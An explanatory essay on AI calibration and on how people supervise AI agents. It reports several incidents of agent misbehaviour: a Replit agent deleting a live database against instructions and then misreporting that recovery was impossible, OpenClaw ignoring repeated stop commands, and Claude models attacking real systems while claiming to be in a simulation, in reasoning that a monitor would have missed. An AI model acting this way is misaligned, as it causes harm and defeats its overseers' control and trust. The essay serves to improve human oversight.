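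Researchers often measure the accuracy of stated confidence by grouping answers with similar confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n/N) |confidence − accuracy|

where n is the number of answers in a group, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over the groups. A score of zero is ideal, but it doesn't guarantee that the statements are useful. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. One says "80% sure" every time. The other says "95% sure" on 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and "20% sure" on the remaining 20, of which four are right. Both have an ECE of zero. But a user who checks the second model's 20 doubtful answers will find 16 of its 20 errors, while the first model gives no clue about where to look.

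Recent work still finds serious problems with models' confidence. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan and colleagues (2025) asked models very difficult questions from many academic fields and found that they often gave wrong answers with high confidence. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that poor calibration underlies many failures that researchers usually study separately, and that standard measures such as expected calibration error (ECE) miss much of it. The paper raises particular concern about models that must decide for themselves whether to act, gather more evidence or ask for help.

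Asking a model how difficult a task is may not help much. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) had models estimate how hard exam questions would be for students. The estimates clustered towards the easy end, and larger models were not reliably better. The models' estimates were also closer to one another than to the students' results. They concerned difficulty for students, not the models' own chances of error, but their similarity is a reason not to treat agreement between two models as independent confirmation.

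Developers' reports on new models include measurements that users could not easily make themselves. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, compared the model's internal probabilities with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The two matched closely at first but less well after the training that prepared the model for public use. Such reports also give scores on standard tests. Under Microsoft's design guidelines, designers should help users understand how often an AI system may make mistakes, and a test score gives some idea of that. But users cannot tell from an average score which of their own tasks to check, and those tasks may be quite unlike the test.

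### Telling users where a model fails

If a model's own signals are unreliable, someone else could tell users where it tends to fail. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this with 225 people. Participants looked for fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. For each task, one group worked alone and another saw an AI system's answers. A third group also saw a warning whenever an item belonged to a type that the system handled badly, for example that it was only 20% accurate on such items. The researchers simulated the AI's answers so they could control the errors.

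People with both the AI answers and the warnings did better on the reviews and the birds than people working alone. They did no better on the satellite images, which people could already classify with about 90% accuracy. However, adding the warnings to the AI answers did not significantly improve overall accuracy on any task. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

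The warnings helped most with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw the AI's answers without warnings did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the warnings prevented this. In the task of spotting fake reviews, the warnings did not help with the items they covered. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI's answer was doubtful but not whether to override it. A review could only be real or fake, so when the system was 20% accurate, choosing the opposite of its answer would have been right 80% of the time. A warning to choose the other answer might have worked better.

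People who know a system's weakness can override the system or change the conditions that make it fail. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a strategy game in which researchers designed AI players to fail in particular situations. One stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. People who understood this could use their own units to draw enemies out of that area, much as a driver can switch off cruise control before a winding road.

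Learning how a system works is different from learning where it fails, and may not make people check it better. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing assistants to write a job application letter in up to 20 minutes. An assistant based on GPT-3.5 suggested ways to continue the text, and the researchers made it add a spelling or grammar mistake to two of every five suggestions. Half the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, while the other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it generated and filtered suggestions.

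The second group understood the assistant better but made more language errors for the length of their letters. The difference was moderate and statistically significant (two-sided p ≈ 0.025). This group also accepted more faulty suggestions relative to letter length, although that analysis was exploratory. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions, or in the relevance, flow and tone of their letters.

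Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have made people trust the assistant too much. The second group rated the assistant easier to use, but the difference was not significant once the researchers corrected for the number of ratings they had compared. Language background could also account for the result, because 16 of the 24 people in the first group were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 in the second. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on accepting faulty suggestions, but a study this small could easily miss one. Their pilot study of eight people showed the opposite pattern, with errors in 22% of the suggestions accepted by people who saw the basic video and 11% of those accepted by people who saw the fuller one.

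The experiment is therefore weak evidence that explaining how an assistant works does harm. It also doesn't test what happens when people learn a system's limits, because the fuller video explained how the assistant produced its suggestions but not where they would go wrong. Most participants noticed the mistakes anyway. They needed to correct them or choose other suggestions, which the video didn't train them to do.

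### How fast a list of limits goes stale

Warnings about AI models often outlast the models they describe. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, from November 2026, opens with mistakes by GPT-4o, released in 2024, such as miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". In *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI*, Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) warn that the line between what models can and cannot do is invisible and moving, yet their list of weaknesses includes models from 2024 scoring below 2% on a difficult mathematics test. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) says that developers may fix the failure it uses as an example before the article appears.

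Scores on Humanity's Last Exam give an idea of how quickly models improve. Phan and colleagues reported a best score of 8% on the full set of questions in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% with tools. The tools may account for part of the gain, but a user who still expected a model to fail almost every such question would be badly wrong. It would also be wrong to expect Fable 5.2 to get them all right, since it missed about one in four.

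Users who believe in a limit the model no longer has will check its work needlessly, and users who don't know about a limit will miss harmful errors. Suppose that missing one error is as bad as doing 100 checks, so checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 1%. If a new version of a model cuts the error rate on a certain kind of task from 20% to 0.2%, a user who still checks every result does 1,000 checks to catch two errors, and missing both would have been only as bad as doing 200 checks. If the error rate instead rises from 0.2% to 20% on a task the user has stopped checking, the user misses 200 errors in 1,000 results, which is as bad as doing 20,000 checks.

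In this example, missing a new limit does far more harm than checking for one that no longer applies. But someone who finds nothing wrong in hundreds of needless checks may stop checking altogether, even where checks are still useful.

Users can look for changes by testing each new version on a saved set of tasks with known answers. They should start with the kind of work they no longer check. In the hospital example, the new version is wrong about 2% of all patients but nearly 7% of elderly ones. Testing it on 30 cases chosen from all patients would have a 45% chance of revealing at least one error, while testing it on 30 elderly patients would have an 87% chance. Even if the model were right about all 30 elderly patients, its true error rate for that group could still be nearly 10%, so the doctor should keep checking some real predictions for elderly patients too. Recording the model's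 version and the test date beside each known limit would show the doctor which limits to retest.

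## Supervising AI agents

A user can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an AI agent may act on its own mistake before anyone checks. Its user needs to know which tasks the model tends to get wrong, what the agent can access, when it will stop and ask, and whether a command to stop it will work.

### The operator's functions during an agent's run

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a billing program. The programmer decides what to hand over, writes the instructions and sets which files the agent may change. They can read its log as it works and interrupt if something looks wrong. Afterwards they test the repair, and may learn that the agent tends to rewrite more code than necessary. The programmer's job includes all five functions that Sheridan and Hennessy listed.

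In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) divide supervision into planning and instructing before an agent's run, monitoring and intervening during it, and learning after it. They think supervision is weakest during the run, because a supervisor who checks every action loses the benefit of delegating, while one who looks only at overall results may discover a harmful pattern too late.

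AI agents can do damage faster than a person can react. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 reported incidents into 12 kinds of failure. In one incident, a coding agent deleted a live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Bainbridge saw no useful role for an operator when a system fails that fast.

Agents also take many steps, so small risks add up. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A series of steps can cause harm even when each one looks reasonable. Baum and colleagues imagine an agent that manages a research leader's email and declines meetings for good individual reasons, such as a full diary. Over a week, it turns away mostly students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to that pattern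 but could not see it in any single refusal.

As with language models in general, nobody can give the user of an AI agent a complete list of conditions for safe use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent chooses its sources and tools as it works, so testers cannot specify all its inputs beforehand. An agent that keeps a memory may also behave differently a few weeks after a test, even if nobody has updated the software.

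An agent, unlike a cruise control, can describe its own work, but the description may be wrong. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. It then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. Users need a record of an agent's actions that doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

Most research on supervisory control involved trained operators of machines with fixed functions. Wang and colleagues note that the people supervising AI agents are often ordinary users who describe open-ended tasks in everyday language.

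### How people supervise a coding agent

The most detailed figures on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic, which sells a coding agent called Claude Code. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40%.

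Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is the work between the user's request and the agent's next stop.) Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

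Most of this supervision concerns short pieces of work, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter.

Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. It asked the user to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and asked for approval before acting in 11%.

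An agent's questions involve the user without requiring constant attention. But they cover only the doubts that the agent detects, and models' stated confidence does not reliably predict their errors. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. The absence of a question is reassuring only if the agent usually asks before making a serious mistake, which the study did not measure.

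### Better aim or growing complacency

The rise in automatic approval could mean people have learned where the agent needs watching, or have become complacent. The rise in interruptions seems to support the first explanation, since complacent users would presumably interrupt less. But people interrupt for many reasons. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone.

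The table shows how the same interruption rate could occur under good or poor supervision. The interruption counts match the rates in the study, but the other figures are invented.

| User, over 1,000 turns | Turns that go wrong | Interruptions | Wrong turns interrupted | Share of wrong turns interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New user | 100 | 50 | 40 | 40% |
| Experienced, with better aim | 100 | 90 | 75 | 75% |
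| Experienced, interrupting mostly for other reasons | 100 | 90 | 25 | 25% |
| Experienced, with harder tasks | 300 | 90 | 75 | 25% |

Anthropic says that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder work. The interruption rate also doesn't count the actions that new users refuse when the agent asks for approval, so some of the experienced users' extra interruptions may replace those refusals.

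Anthropic's figures on experience cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may also have supervised differently from the start.

Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The agent itself improved over those months, so these figures are weak evidence of whether its supervisors improved too.

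To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how many errors people catch. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many its overseer finds. If the same people found more as they gained experience, without interrupting more good work, they would have become better at choosing when to interrupt. If they found fewer, even in work where a mistake would be serious, that would point to complacency. Planting errors in both trivial and important work would show whether people focus their attention on the important work.

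Other measures are harder to interpret. Mitchell and colleagues propose watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. Shorter reviews could mean that attention is fading, but operators also read faster once they have learned where to look. Approval rates are ambiguous too. Richard and colleagues observe that they rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approving becomes a habit, and recommend recording when operators reject a recommendation and why. Any such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues admit, and managers could use the data to judge employees.

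Anthropic's data show that experienced users still supervise their agents, but can't show whether those users catch the serious errors. The data also come almost entirely from software work, where people can test the result before releasing it. Whether users catch serious errors matters more as people spend more time with agents. In a later report, Anthropic put average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week.

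### An instruction that disappeared

An incident in February 2026 shows that an experienced user can miss a limit despite testing. Summer Yue, who worked on AI safety and alignment at Meta, used OpenClaw, an agent running on a small computer at home, to tidy an email inbox. Goldman (2026) reports in *Fortune* that Yue had first tried the agent for weeks on a test inbox, where it worked.

Yue then gave the agent access to the real inbox, which was much larger. The instruction, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, was to suggest what to archive or delete and "don't action until I tell you to". A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software condenses the earlier part in a process called compaction. According to Yue, the instruction to wait was lost in compaction.

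The agent began deleting email. Screenshots described by Willison show Yue asking the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, Yue sent "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent continued, and one of its comments mentioned looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

Reports differ on the damage. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) says it deleted hundreds of emails. The cause is also uncertain. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the compaction explanation to Yue. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue says they had removed all the "be proactive" instructions they could find from the agent's files, and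 wonders whether they missed something. A lost instruction would not by itself explain why the agent carried on after three new messages telling it to stop.

If Yue's explanation is right, the weeks of testing provided almost no information about the failure, because the test inbox was too small to trigger compaction. Drivers who have never encountered a stopped vehicle are in the same position. The limit was easy to miss, although Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". Nothing about the inbox looked dangerous, and the agent gave no sign that it had lost the instruction.

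Someone who knew about compaction could have tested the agent on a copy of the large inbox, or put the restriction somewhere compaction couldn't affect, for example by giving the agent an account that could read email but not delete it. Wang and colleagues classify the case as a failure of intervention, because Yue noticed the problem in time to save some of the email but could not regain control by sending messages. Before relying on a stop command, a user should know whether it works while the agent is busy.

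### A false picture on both sides

Yue knew the inbox was real, but in four cybersecurity tests that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, the testers and the AI models both wrongly assumed that the exercise was sealed off from the outside world. An outside partner had built the tests, in which a Claude model had to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and the models broke into real organisations' systems.

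The models responded differently to evidence that they were acting on real systems. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong signs that it was not. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It stopped its attack when it realised the mistake, but in most re-runs it kept going.

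Anthropic first reported three of the incidents in July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It then regarded them as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that the internet was simulated. By September it had decided that it had taken those statements too much at face value, and it thought the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic's first search, through 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident.

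Like the Therac-25 operators, the testers were wrong about the state of the system when they acted. The Therac-25 operators had no way to see the true state, but a tester could have checked the isolation by trying to reach an outside website before the exercise began. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

Correcting the models' beliefs about whether the systems were real might not have been enough. When Anthropic re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 was more responsive, and went ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. Telling an agent what it may attack could therefore matter as much as telling it where it is operating.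 The original instructions had not said which systems were in scope.

The case also shows the risk of relying on an agent's explanation of its own actions. Anthropic tested a new automatic monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that the systems were simulated. A human supervisor who judged the run by the same reasoning could have made the same mistake.

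These tests involved orders to attack a computer and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

### Does agent design weaken supervision?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agent designs make users worse at supervising agents. Users have to pursue their own goal while judging whether each action is safe. When an agent keeps asking for approval, they develop "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. They take shortcuts to keep up. Experienced developers in one study treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Over time, users also lose the skills they need to judge the work, as Bainbridge warned.

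Developers may train agents on users' approvals, treating approval as a sign that the agent did well. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, this training could favour confident summaries and simple-looking plans. The next version would then be even easier to approve without thinking.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. Developers' own accounts and early studies of coding agents provide evidence of approval fatigue and shortcuts. Much of the evidence on weakened thinking comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility in a position paper that does not test it. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt more often gives reason to doubt that people simply supervise less over time, though it doesn't show that their judgement has stayed sound.

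One objection is that better tools will solve the problem by giving users clearer explanations and records. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but reply that people seldom read explanations closely, that explanations can be wrong, and that no display relieves the fatigue of a long session. Another is that agents will need less supervision as they become better aligned with what users want. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on future progress, while people are using agents now. They add that training on people's preferences could make matters worse if people prefer agreeable, confident answers.

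The proposed remedies are for both developers and employers. An agent could ask users to record their own view before it shows a recommendation, or present its changes together after finishing a logical unit of work. Employers could schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the task without AI, and assign reviews to someone who doesn't benefit from a quick approval. Some of these remedies would be unpopular, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to reduce over-reliance.

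Anthropic opposes rules that would require people to approve every action an agent takes, saying they would create friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the research on approval fatigue supports it.

### Setting the limits before the agent starts

If people can't usefully check every action, they can do more of their supervising before and after the agent runs. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. The user writes down what the agent is for and what it must respect, inspects what it did, and revises the document for the next run. The table applies their four kinds of document content to the research leader's email agent.

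| Content | Example |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Sort messages and arrange meetings, giving students priority over journalists |
| Boundaries | Do not delete messages or forward unpublished work |
| Considerations | The leader's duty to supervise students, and the group's need for confidentiality |
| Reasons to hand back control | The agent is unsure, the request is unusual, or refusals to students are piling up |

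In the last row, the user can still intervene live but decides in advance what should trigger the intervention. This row also covers the pattern of declined meetings, which checks on single actions would miss.

A document affects an agent's behavior only if something makes the agent follow it. Baum and colleagues describe three ways to do this: training the agent to respond to such reasons, building restrictions into its decision-making, and restricting it from outside, for instance with limited permissions or an automatic alarm. Yue had set a sensible boundary, but it seems to have existed only as text in the session. An outside restriction would have held even if the agent lost that text.

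Anticipatory oversight has weaknesses, some of which Baum and colleagues raise themselves. It could become paperwork that creates an illusion of control, and it takes time and attention that many users lack. Users also cannot write down limits they don't know about, so the inspection after each run matters. Someone who never reads the log will keep the same gaps in their knowledge. Baum and colleagues accept that present systems may be unable to meet their requirements, in which case they say people should postpone high-risk uses instead of lowering the standard. Their case is philosophical, and they leave open how well people write and revise such documents in practice.

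Organisations can divide this work among several people. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes people who correct single outputs as they appear from people who look for trends over days or weeks and change the system. A secretary might catch one meeting that an agent wrongly declined, while a manager reviewing the month's refusals would be more likely to notice that most went to students.

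### When to take control back

A written trigger still needs a threshold. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) proposes basing the decision to take back control partly on the agent's recent errors, because errors tend to cluster. For example, a coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, and the confusing result can mislead it again.

They represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. In a simplified form, the error rate at time t is

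λ(t) = μ + Σ α e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the normal rate, tᵢ are the times of past errors, α is the rise in the rate after each error, and β sets how fast the effect fades. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent normally makes one error in ten hours, that each error adds one per hour to the rate, and that this addition halves every 30 minutes. In a normal ten-minute period the chance of an error is under 2%. Just after an error it is about 15%. If the user's threshold for stepping in is 5%, a single error justifies taking over, and the user can hand back control after a little over an hour without another.

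Yan and colleagues used records of coding agents and of agents doing tasks with competing goals to test whether past errors help predict later ones. In both sets of records, a model that used past errors predicted later ones better than a model that did not. They call this analysis exploratory. The coding test contained only 52 errors, and the researchers' labels for them were provisional.

A simulation compared policies for when a person should take control, counting the cost of the person's time and of each handover. A policy that responded to recent errors did better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. The best amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. In runs that began under AI control, the person was in charge 0.9% of the time when the knock-on effect of errors was half its standard strength, 46.4% at standard strength and 73.6% at one and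 a half times. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 75% to 125% of its standard level cut the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A company would need good estimates of both the knock-on effect and the fixed cost before it could use such a policy.

The simulation also assumes that checking makes further errors less likely and that the supervisor learns of each error promptly. The second assumption is doubtful, since people can be slow to notice when an automated aid becomes less reliable. Yan and colleagues say that late detection could let errors build up before the person takes over, and might make steady supervision more valuable.

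A good recent record can also mislead. Yue's agent had worked well for weeks, so a rule based only on recent errors would have supported giving it more freedom just before it met a limit for the first time. Knowing an agent's limits can alert operators to a failure that has never happened, while tracking its errors can show them that something unforeseen has begun to go wrong. Neither is quick enough to save a database that disappears in nine seconds. Yan and colleagues treat restricted permissions and separation from live systems as the first line of defence.

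### What the EU AI Act requires overseers to understand

Under Article 14(4) of the EU AI Act, as Baum and colleagues quote it, people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, override or reverse that output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. Mitchell and colleagues note that overseers must stay alert to automation bias as well, the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong.

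The EU AI Act requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills. The oversight measures must also suit the system's risks, degree of autonomy and setting. These duties do not require a person to approve every action, and Baum and colleagues argue that anticipatory oversight is compatible with Article 14. The duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which probably do not include an agent that tidies one person's inbox.

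Under the Act's original timetable, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for many systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies need to check the current timetable before relying on these dates.

Meeting the requirements would not guarantee good supervision. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone could do it at each decision. Gaube and colleagues would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. By that standard, a company with a trained overseer and a stop button would still have to check whether the overseer notices real failures and whether the button works once the agent is running.
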